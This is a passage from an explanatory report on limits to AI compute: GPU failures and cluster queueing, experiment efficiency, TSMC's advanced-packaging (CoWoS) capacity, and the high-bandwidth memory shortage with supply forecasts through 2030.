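Breakdowns also take up chip time. Suppose that a GPU fails once every five years on average. A run on 20,000 of them would suffer a failure about every 2.2 hours, and one failure can stop the whole run. Engineers save the state of the model at regular intervals and restart from the last saved copy. With hourly copies, each failure would destroy half an hour of work on average, or 23% of the run's time. Saving every ten minutes would cut the loss to about 4%, plus the time spent saving and restarting. Laboratories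 can also keep spare machines ready to replace broken ones, but researchers can't use those spares for long experiments.

### Why waits grow sharply near full use

Laboratories want to keep expensive chips busy, but a busy cluster makes researchers wait. The simplest formula for the wait is

mean wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × mean job length

where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. The derivation takes two steps. A new job must wait for all the jobs ahead of it, so the mean wait *W* equals the average number of jobs present, *N*, times the mean job length, *S*. The average number present equals the rate at which jobs arrive, *a*, times the average time each one stays, which is *W* + *S*. Together these give *W* = *aS*(*W* + *S*). Since *aS* is the amount of work arriving per unit of time, it equals *u*, and solving for *W* gives the formula.

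For jobs that average six hours, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Mean wait, in job lengths | Mean wait for six-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 1 day |
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 days |
| 95% | 19 | 4.8 days |
| 99% | 99 | 25 days |

Jobs arrive unevenly, and only spare capacity can clear the backlog after a rush. A machine at 80% use has a fifth of its time free for catching up, but at 95% it has only a twentieth, so a backlog lasts much longer and the next rush often comes before it has cleared.

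The formula assumes one machine that handles one job at a time, in order of arrival. Jobs must arrive at random, and nobody may hold back because the queue is long. Job lengths must follow an exponential distribution, in which short jobs are common and long ones rare. (This is why the derivation can count the job already running as a full job length: under that distribution, its expected remaining time is the same however long it has run.)

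Real clusters differ from all of this, most of all because they have many GPUs, so a small job can take whichever comes free next. With 100 GPUs and jobs that need one each, the corresponding formula gives a mean wait of about a tenth of a job length at 95% use, instead of 19 job lengths. A job that needs the entire cluster gets no such benefit, so the simple formula is much more accurate for it.

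Waits are also longer because AI jobs range from minutes to months, which is more variation than an exponential distribution has. For a single machine with random arrivals, the wait is (1 + *v*)/2 times what it would be with exponential job lengths, where *v* is the variance of job lengths divided by the square of their mean. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, *v* is 9 and the wait is five times as long. A scheduler that lets short jobs go first can remove much of the added wait.

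It is also easy to use the wrong value for *u*. The queue depends on the share of time that GPUs are reserved, even if they are idle. That is why jobs could wait for days on the mostly idle university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored. The formula also leaves out how users react to the queue. Users requested a single GPU for most jobs on that cluster, which Sheinberg and colleagues think makes sense given how much longer the larger jobs waited.

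### Waits and failures in published logs

AI companies rarely publish logs of their clusters, and most of the public logs are several years old. Waits were short on the Microsoft cluster in the 2019 study. In one group's share of that cluster, 25% of jobs that used more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes, compared with 10% of jobs that used one GPU.

*Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) found that waiting time was spread very unevenly among users. Each cluster had 200 to 400 users, most of whom hardly queued. On one cluster, three users accounted for over 70% of all waiting time, so the mean wait there matched almost nobody's experience. None of the three was among the ten heaviest users.

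*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found a different pattern. Small, short evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, waited longest. This can happen when managers reserve most of a cluster for pretraining and leave evaluations to share the rest. On one of the clusters, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but took 94% of GPU time.

That 94% can be consistent with the finding that final runs take a minority of research spending. Denain and Wu count only the runs behind released models as final runs, while a pretraining job may be a large experiment or produce a model that the company never releases. A company can also run its experiments on a different cluster.

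Failures were common in both of the later logs. In 2021 most users completed a low share of their GPU jobs, so the problem wasn't limited to a few careless people. Some of the unfinished jobs may still have been useful, since a researcher can cancel a run after learning enough from it. These records are too old to give a failure rate for today's laboratories, which have newer hardware and AI agents monitoring their jobs.

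### What happens when proposals come faster

A cluster that is busy 80% of the time has room for a quarter more work. If researchers submitted 15% more experiments of the same size, use would rise to 92%, and the mean wait in the simple formula would go from 4 job lengths to 11.5. With 25% more, jobs would arrive as fast as the cluster could finish them, and the queue would grow without limit.

Now suppose the researchers think thirty times faster and propose thirty times as many experiments. Running them all would take 24 times the cluster's capacity, so only one in 24 could run. If those were no better than before, the laboratory would get at most a quarter more results. To gain more than that, the researchers would have to pick better experiments or design smaller ones.

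Smaller experiments let researchers run more of them and wait less for each. If the researchers submitted thirty times as many jobs, each a thirtieth as long, the cluster would stay at 80% use and the mean wait would fall thirtyfold, because the wait is proportional to job length. How far laboratories can shrink their experiments depends on whether the results carry over to large models.

### Getting more findings from the same chips

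Small tests can save a lot of computing. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the compute. Researchers can try a hundred ideas at that scale with the compute needed for one larger run, and then test the most promising idea at the larger scale.

They can also stop weak runs early. Take sixteen versions of a method. Running all of them to the end costs sixteen full runs. Under a scheme called successive halving, researchers run all sixteen for a sixteenth of the full length, keep the better half, double the length, and repeat until one version remains. The total is three full runs:

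1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3

The danger is that a method that starts slowly but finishes well will be among the first to go.

Finding bugs before launch matters most for large jobs. A program that crashes in its first minute on 1,000 GPUs uses little computing, but its owner may have waited days for those GPUs and will now have to queue again. Researchers can catch many such errors by first running a few training steps on one or two GPUs. They can catch others without an experimental run by reading the code carefully, which suits researchers who think quickly and have to wait for chips anyway.

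Some jobs waste GPU time by holding a GPU during work that doesn't need one. In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, a job that tested a model's programming ability spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19% checking whether the model's programs worked. If neither step tied up the GPU, the same chips could run almost twice as many of these tests. Small jobs can also share a GPU. The jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues logged used only 16% of the cluster's GPU memory on average, which suggests that many of them could have shared one.

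A laboratory with several kinds of chip can save by matching jobs to hardware. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

Gains in utilization are limited because no chip can exceed its maximum speed. If pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of that maximum, as Denain and Wu assume, perfect software would get three to seven times as much arithmetic from the same chips, and real software would get less. Experiments probably start at lower utilization, so they have more room to improve. The gains from choosing better experiments have no such arithmetic limit.

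Companies behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments that competitors have already run and put more of their chips into final runs. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this expectation. Anthropic has also accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Epoch AI estimates that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

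## What limits the supply of advanced chip packaging?

Nearly all leading AI chips pass through one kind of production line, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) joins finished processors to their memory. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Demand for CoWoS has exceeded supply since 2023, according to SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026).

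### How an AI chip goes together

Manufacture begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. TSMC builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, tests it, and cuts it into rectangles called dies. A wafer holds dozens of AI processor dies, also called logic dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical yield, the share of dies that work, at 50% to 85%. Large dies fail more often because they have more area where a defect can occur.

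Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from other companies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it by stacking memory dies.

On the packaging line, machines place the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The interposers are still part of an uncut wafer at this point, hence the "chip-on-wafer" in the name. Tens of thousands of tiny solder bumps connect the parts, and machines heat the assembly three times to melt the solder. TSMC or a partner then cuts the wafer into separate packages and bonds each to a substrate, a stiffer board whose coarser wiring connects to the rest of the computer. Final testing follows. Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks from the start of packaging to the sale of the chip.

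In ordinary packaging, a processor sits directly on the substrate, with its memory elsewhere on the circuit board. That works for a laptop, but an AI processor does so much arithmetic that it would spend most of its time waiting for data. It needs thousands of short connections to its memory, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit them close enough together. Longer wires would also use more power.

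### How many packages fit on a wafer

Chip designers keep making packages bigger to hold more processors and memory. They measure the size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimeters. The Taiwanese commentator 黃 (2026), in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, gives the current maximum as 5.5 reticles. The arithmetic for a package of that size is:

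area of one interposer = 5.5 × 858 ≈ 4,700 square mm

area of the wafer = π × 150² ≈ 70,700 square mm

70,700 / 4,700 ≈ 15

A wafer has enough area for 15 interposers, but they are rectangular and the wafer is round, so much of the edge is wasted. 黃 estimates that packages use only about 45% of the area, which leaves about seven per wafer. That may be pessimistic for this size, because a square interposer of 4,700 square mm is 69 mm on a side, and nine would just fit in a three-by-three grid. If all of TSMC's lines made only this size, at 130,000 wafers a month, fitting nine per wafer instead of seven would yield about 260,000 more packages a month.

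TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles by 2028, each with around 10 processor dies and 20 memory stacks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). A square interposer of that size would measure 110 mm on a side, and only three would fit on a wafer, down from nine. Each package would hold about two and a half times as much, so the total usable area per wafer would fall by only about 15%. The larger effect on supply is that each chip sold would take up more of the packaging line.

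### Which component was scarcest in 2025?

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's packaging, memory and advanced logic went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. It later revised the figures.

| Component | Share used by the four designers in 2025, first estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | Over 90% | About 87% |
| HBM, by value | Over 90% | About 90% |
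| Advanced logic | About 12% | About 10% |

None of the companies publishes these shares, so Epoch AI had to build them up from other data. It estimated the number of chips sold from company revenue, then moved each sale back in time to when the factory would have used the parts: about ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging and memory. It added chips that companies had made but not sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that American export rules had stranded. Then it converted chips into wafers:

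CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

To estimate total supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result because TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity. It took the size of the memory market from suppliers' statements. For packaging, it used analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and drew a straight line between them. To measure uncertainty, it repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

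The packaging estimate rests on the weakest data, because TSMC does not disclose its capacity. Epoch AI's figure of 187,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2024 is close to JP Morgan's 192,000, but both may draw on the same industry talk. An error of a few percentage points wouldn't matter much, given the gap between 87% and 10%.

To double AI chip production in 2025, the four AI chip designers would have needed about 20% of the world's advanced logic and 174% of its CoWoS capacity. They could have got the logic by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, who use the same wafers. Apple alone probably used more of the newest wafers than all four AI designers combined. But they couldn't have bought enough CoWoS capacity at any price unless someone built new lines.

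A high share alone doesn't prove a shortage. Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys CoWoS, so their share would be high even if demand were weak and some lines stood idle. The quarterly figures are more informative. The four designers used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year, as TSMC added lines faster than they could fill them. Other designers used some of the remaining capacity, and the rest went unused. Stocks of one version of CoWoS built up in mid-2025, while supply of the version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need stayed tight.

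Packaging was the main limit on the supply of AI chips until about the spring of 2025. Memory then became the main limit, and by the last quarter of the year the four designers were using 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### From 15,000 wafers a month to 130,000

TSMC's packaging capacity has grown about ninefold in three years. The figures in the table below for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 are estimates that Nenni collected in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* and that Epoch AI relied on. The 2026 range comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The 2027 figure is market talk that Chen (2026) reported in July in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

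| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

The last figure comes from Taiwan's TechNews, as cited in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which also gives 130,000 for the end of 2026. TSMC has confirmed neither number, but in May 2026 it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce cites. Growth of 80% a year is a 19-fold rise over five years, so a capacity of 200,000 in 2027 would imply about 10,600 in 2022. That fits the 13,000 to 16,000 reported a year later. The 2027 figure is therefore at least consistent with TSMC's forecast, but the 2028 figure has no such support because the forecast ends in 2027.

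In 2024, supply-chain sources quoted by the hardware site TechPowerUp expected capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, which was too high. That December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast of 90,000 for the end of 2026, which now looks much too low. If the present plans hold, capacity will nearly double in 2026, then grow by about 50% in 2027 and 30% in 2028.

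### Is packaging still the limit?

The packaging shortage eased in 2025 but had returned by July 2026, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). He also welcomed a rival packaging process from Intel, because TSMC earns most of its money from making wafers and would sell more of them if another company could package the dies. This is good evidence that packaging was limiting the supply of at least some chips whose logic dies TSMC could have made.

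The wafers used to make logic chips are now in short supply too. The labels "5-nanometer" and "3-nanometer" refer to successive generations of manufacturing process. In 2025 most Nvidia chips came from the 5-nanometer family. Many AI chips have since moved to 3-nanometer lines, where most phone and laptop processors are still made, so both groups now want the same wafers. TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, according to TrendForce, and customers were still queuing. When an analyst on the July call asked whether demand for the most advanced wafers exceeded supply by more than 30% to 50%, Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that wafer and packaging capacity were both still short in September.

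AI chip designers can still outbid other customers for wafers, but those customers have less capacity left to give up. Smartphones accounted for 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, for 66%. Epoch AI's component figures stop at the end of 2025, so the 10% share for logic doesn't reflect changes in the market since then.

Wafers, packaging and memory are all scarce, so increasing the supply of one helps only until another runs short. TSMC's packaging shortage will probably ease before its wafer shortage. TrendForce reported that institutional investors expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% in June 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. New 3-nanometer factories take longer. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC said on its October call that its second Arizona factory would start volume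 production in the third quarter of 2027 and an extra one in Tainan in the first half of 2028.

Investors' estimates of the gap may be too high, because customers who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need. Still, the reported price rises are a sign that the shortage persists. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited supply-chain reports of an increase of up to 20%, which TSMC has not confirmed.

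A price rise of that size would do little to reduce demand. Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up $8.3 billion of the $52.1 billion that the four designers spent on chip components in 2025, so paying 20% more for packaging would raise their component spending by about 3%. TrendForce reported in April that a CoWoS wafer costs $10,000 on average. With nine packages per wafer, the increase would add about $220 to the cost of each chip.

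### What sets the pace of expansion

Packaging lines are cheap by the standards of chipmaking. A factory for advanced logic needs lithography machines that cost more than $150 million each, but CoWoS doesn't require them. TSMC will spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, with 10% to 20% going to packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items combined. The company could afford to spend more on packaging, so a lack of money doesn't explain the delay.

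One limit is the time it takes to get packaging tools. In July, Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months, and Tom's Hardware gave eight months in October. If TSMC ordered an additional line in January, the tools would arrive around September. After installation and eight weeks of packaging and testing, the first extra chips could go on sale around the end of the year at the earliest, if TSMC already had a building for the line. TSMC has sometimes saved time by buying a building, such as its Tainan packaging plant, which used to be a factory of the display maker Innolux. By contrast, a packaging plant in Arizona is not due until 2029.

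TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it works with toolmakers well in advance. That is consistent with the reports of long lead times, since an eight-month wait for tools hardly slows an expansion planned two years ahead. But the wait does slow changes to the plan, and demand for AI chips has repeatedly exceeded what was planned for. TSMC caused some of the delay itself. In July, toolmakers were still waiting for it to decide how to divide its orders among them, and they feared this would make deliveries late.

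Other inputs can delay a packaging line after the tools arrive. SemiMedia reports that the shortage has spread to substrates and key raw materials. Substrates contain woven glass cloth, and large packages need a special grade that expands very little when heated, because a warped substrate can crack the solder joints above it. Only a few companies make that cloth, so substrate makers can't quickly switch suppliers. Wei said in July that test machines were also in short supply because some customers' products now need more testing. A new line also needs trained engineers to tune it.

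Better yields could increase the supply of packages by only about 2%. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported in May that over 98% of packages already work. High yields matter more for cost, because when a package fails, the working processors and memory in it are lost too. Yields may be hard to keep that high as packages grow toward 14 reticles, since larger packages bend more when heated and have more joints that can fail.

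The remaining limit is TSMC's caution about adding capacity. A 3-nanometer factory can switch to phone chips if AI demand falls, but a CoWoS line has few other customers. Wei told analysts that he believes each customer's forecast, yet "all the truth together is not a truth", because each company plans to win a large share of the market and they can't all succeed. TSMC therefore checks how far its customers' data centers have progressed, to make sure that its chips won't end up in storage. To an AI laboratory this looks like underinvestment, but TSMC has to consider the cost of equipment that might stand idle for years.

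### Who else can package AI chips?

Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to Chen and Chen (*TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*). That gives every other chip designer a strong reason to look for another packaging supplier.

The most immediate help comes from companies that specialize in assembling and testing other firms' chips, such as Amkor in the United States and Taiwan's ASE, with its subsidiary SPIL. TrendForce reported that TSMC's partners would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000, of which they would supply about 30%. Some work directly with TSMC, which agreed in 2024 to develop packaging with Amkor in Arizona. But *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that outside packaging firms were raising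 prices as the shortage spread to them.

Intel's EMIB process replaces the full-size interposer with small silicon bridges, set into the substrate only where two dies meet. This wastes much less silicon as packages grow, because no huge interposer has to be cut from a round wafer. Intel is promoting the newest version, EMIB-T, for custom AI chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. Intel's American factories also appeal to some buyers.

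However, Intel's connections are laid out differently, so to move an existing chip there, engineers have to redesign the package, check that it survives heating and cooling, and bring a new line up to an acceptable yield. 黃 estimates that qualification and the move to volume production take at least two to three years, and thinks customers announced most of the switches to signal that they are spreading their risk. According to the same commentary, Intel has little capacity for Foveros, another of its packaging processes, and reserves most of it for its own products, while Samsung's equivalent is behind in production experience and design software. Wei said in October that he believed no other company had yet produced five-reticle packages in volume. He is not a neutral judge, but Intel and Samsung would need to show large shipments to prove him wrong.

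TSMC's next process, CoPoS, is designed to reduce the waste at the edge of round wafers by assembling chips on rectangular panels, at first 310 mm on a side. Sixteen of the square 5.5-reticle interposers would fit on such a panel, compared with nine on a wafer. They would cover 79% of the panel's area, close to the 80% or more that 黃 expects. TSMC plans pilot production for mid-2027, and TrendForce expects full-scale production between 2028 and 2029, so panels will not relieve the present shortage.

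None of these alternatives would relieve the shortage of 3-nanometer wafers, since TSMC would still make most of the dies. Amkor, Intel and the panel lines will also need memory stacks from the same three companies that supply TSMC.

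## Why is high-bandwidth memory scarce?

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The three companies have already sold most of what they can make in 2027, and none expects supply to catch up with demand in 2028.

### Why a fast chip waits for its memory

For each token that a language model generates, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does one multiplication with each. If each parameter takes up one byte, an H100 could do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one parameter. A chip working on a single text would therefore spend over 99% of its time waiting for data.

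The speed of the memory thus limits how fast a model can write. Nvidia's Rubin chip has eight HBM stacks, which hold 288 gigabytes (GB) in all, and each stack has 2,048 data lines. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) puts the speed of each line at 8 to 11.7 gigabits per second. At 10 gigabits, with eight bits to a byte, the arithmetic is:

bandwidth = 8 stacks × 2,048 lines × 10 / 8 ≈ 20,500 GB per second

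time to read the whole memory = 288 / 20,500 ≈ 0.014 seconds

A model that filled the memory and used every parameter for every token could generate at most 71 tokens a second, however fast the processor. The limit is higher if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token or runs across several chips.

Companies avoid most of the waiting by having a chip write many texts at once, since it can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. But each text needs its own cache of intermediate results, which grows as the text gets longer. Suppose the parameters take 200 GB, leaving 88 GB for caches. With caches of 1 GB, the chip can work on 88 texts and write about 6,300 tokens a second in total. If the texts grow until each cache is 4 GB, the chip has room for only 22, and its output falls to about 1,600 tokens a second.

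Limited memory bandwidth slows reinforcement learning, where each update has to wait for finished attempts. At 71 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes 3.9 hours. TrendForce expects the next generation of memory, HBM4E, to reach 14 to 16 gigabits a second per data line if it passes customers' tests on schedule. Otherwise, Nvidia's next chip will probably use an improved HBM4 that runs at 11 to 12. If the chip still reads 288 GB for each token, the attempt would take about 2.6 hours with the faster memory and 3.4 with the slower. Memory also limits AI systems that do research, because bandwidth restricts how fast each one runs and capacity restricts how many a laboratory can run on a chip.

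### How makers build a stack

HBM is made of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Makers stack the DRAM dies and run the wiring through them to fit thousands of data lines into a small space.

Makers of high-bandwidth memory etch tiny holes into each wafer and fill them with copper, forming vertical wires called through-silicon vias. They then grind the back of the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair, which exposes the ends of the wires, and cut the wafer into dies. They stack eight or twelve dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Solder bumps join each layer to the next, and a filler holds the stack together. Makers test the dies before stacking them, because one bad die can ruin a stack, and test the finished stack again before shipping it.

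Taller stacks fail more often. If each die had a 98% chance of being added without a fault, 85% of eight-die stacks would work, but only 78% of twelve-die stacks and 72% of sixteen-die stacks.

A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce at an event in Seoul in November (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The vertical wires and the circuits for the extra data lines take up silicon that could have stored data, and failed stacks waste more. For example, if a gigabyte took up twice the area and a third of the stacks failed, a maker would need three times the wafer area for each working gigabyte.

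Estimates in TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) allow a rough check. The last column below compares the wafer area per bit of HBM with that of all other DRAM:

| Year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers at year-end | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied wafer area per bit, compared with other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
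| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

These ratios are slightly lower than three to four, perhaps partly because TrendForce rounded the shares. The ratio will probably rise. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) explained that HBM4 dies are larger because they have more data connections. Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 to have even larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, according to 권's *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (2026).

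### How far ahead the makers have sold

In October, SK hynix told investors that it had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it could make through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The claim about 2029 includes sales still under negotiation. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that signed contracts cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

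Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and is still getting requests for more. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, Samsung has also signed long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten others. On its September earnings call, Micron said customers had committed to buy over 75% of its 2027 output. Its 26 long-term contracts require customers to pay whether or not they take delivery, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

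Memory makers gain when buyers believe that a shortage will last, so their forecasts are somewhat suspect. The deposits and the buyers' accounts are better evidence. According to Sean, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, which the company attributes mainly to memory purchases over several years.

TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. It gave this figure at a Goldman Sachs webinar in October and again in Seoul in November. Its September forecast was 121%, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). These figures all come from one firm, so they don't confirm one another. Goldman itself estimated a rise of 100% to 160% for the main suppliers. In August, TrendForce cited lower forecasts of about 79% from UBS and over 50% from other analysts. The later, higher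 forecasts are probably more reliable, because SK hynix and Samsung have now finished negotiating their 2027 prices.

At TrendForce's prices, the memory in a 288 GB chip would rise from about $3,850 to $8,500. Memory was already the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Allowing only for uncertainty about the cost of memory, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the rise looks real. If every component's cost is at its least favorable extreme, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. Spending on these components grew by about $30 billion in 2025, with HBM accounting for roughly $20 billion of that. If the price of memory rose 122% from its late-2025 level and nothing else changed, memory would make up 79% of component spending.

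### How HBM made ordinary memory scarce

Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same lines. By TrendForce's ratio, a company that makes 100 GB of HBM uses wafers that could have produced at least 300 GB of ordinary DRAM. In January, S&P Global (2026) described the result as a shortage of ordinary DRAM. At the time, analysts expected Samsung's revenue per gigabit of ordinary DRAM to rise from $0.36 to $0.79 in 2026.

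HBM prices responded more slowly because makers set them once a year, while ordinary DRAM prices change every quarter. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that talks over 2026 supplies began in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power than sellers. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory was earning more than a wafer of HBM. The prices above give the same result. HBM sells for $1.67 per gigabit but needs three times the wafer area, so it earns about $0.56 on the area that would earn $0.79 as ordinary memory.

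This helps explain the steep rise in HBM prices for 2027. AI chip designers have to pay enough to stop memory makers from moving wafers back to ordinary memory, and they are bidding against companies that need memory for servers, laptops and phones.

AI companies need ordinary memory too, because the servers that hold AI chips use a lot of it. TrendForce reports that cloud companies and server makers cut the memory in their servers in the first half of 2026. Nvidia later halved the amount of one kind of ordinary memory in its next system because it expected shortages through 2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned in September that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). Intel is not one of the big memory makers, so it has less reason than they do to exaggerate the shortage.

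One forecast of cloud companies' spending on memory looks too high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) put DRAM and flash storage at 47% of these companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total capital spending growing by 50% between the two years. That implies spending on everything else would fall by about 9%, which is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's November forecast that shipments of AI chips will grow 54% in 2027.

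### Why supply responds slowly

New chip factories take at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* by CIGI, a Canadian research institute. Samsung told investors that even a large increase in the industry's investment in 2027 would add little to output in 2028. TrendForce's expert at the Goldman webinar blamed long waits for tools and a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where wafers are processed. The expert still expected each of the two Korean companies to add capacity for 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, and most of Samsung's new capacity to go to HBM.

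Makers can also get more memory from existing factories by shrinking the circuits so that each wafer holds more bits. SK hynix says this method is running into limits, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). The company told investors that more factories would not necessarily mean more supply, because advanced products such as HBM take more steps and resources to make.

Each new generation of HBM brings further delays because makers need time to raise yields and customers have to test the stacks with their own chips. In August, TrendForce reported doubts about both yields and customer testing for twelve-die HBM4E. For HBM4, however, SK hynix says its yields have exceeded the original target.

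Makers have also put off hybrid bonding, a new way of joining the dies that connects copper directly to copper. It needs no solder bumps, so more dies fit into the same height, but the surfaces must be extremely flat and clean because a speck of dust can spoil a connection. The industry had considered it for HBM4, but the standards body JEDEC raised the permitted height of a stack from 720 to 775 micrometers, which left enough room for bumps. This spared makers a difficult change during a shortage, but they may still need hybrid bonding for taller stacks.

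Past gluts make companies cautious about building. When prices are high, several makers can build factories at the same time, and prices collapse if demand has weakened by the time the factories open. In early 2023 there were 31 weeks of unsold memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. The market research firm IDC (2026) lists "deliberate supply discipline" among the causes of the present shortage. The shortage is profitable for memory makers. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter, and Micron's gross margin reached 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

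SK hynix is speeding up construction of its new factory buildings but will open the clean rooms in stages and install tools as demand requires. If demand holds up, this saves construction time, and if it doesn't, the company has an empty building instead of idle machines. Long-term contracts also reduce the risk of overbuilding. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second. Its finance chief said the contracts showed enough future demand to justify starting new factories early.

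### When could the shortage end?

One of the earliest forecasts comes from the research firm Counterpoint, which expects memory prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Micron's chief executive expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026).

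| Forecaster | When the forecast was made | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | Prices stabilize around mid-2027 |
| IDC | June 2026 | Shortage lasts beyond 2027 in some key segments |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | DRAM prices rise into the first half of 2028 |
| Samsung | October 2026 | Supply stays tight in 2028 |
| Micron | September 2026 | Market is tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, with no end in sight |
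| SK hynix | October 2026 | Shortage lasts through 2030 |

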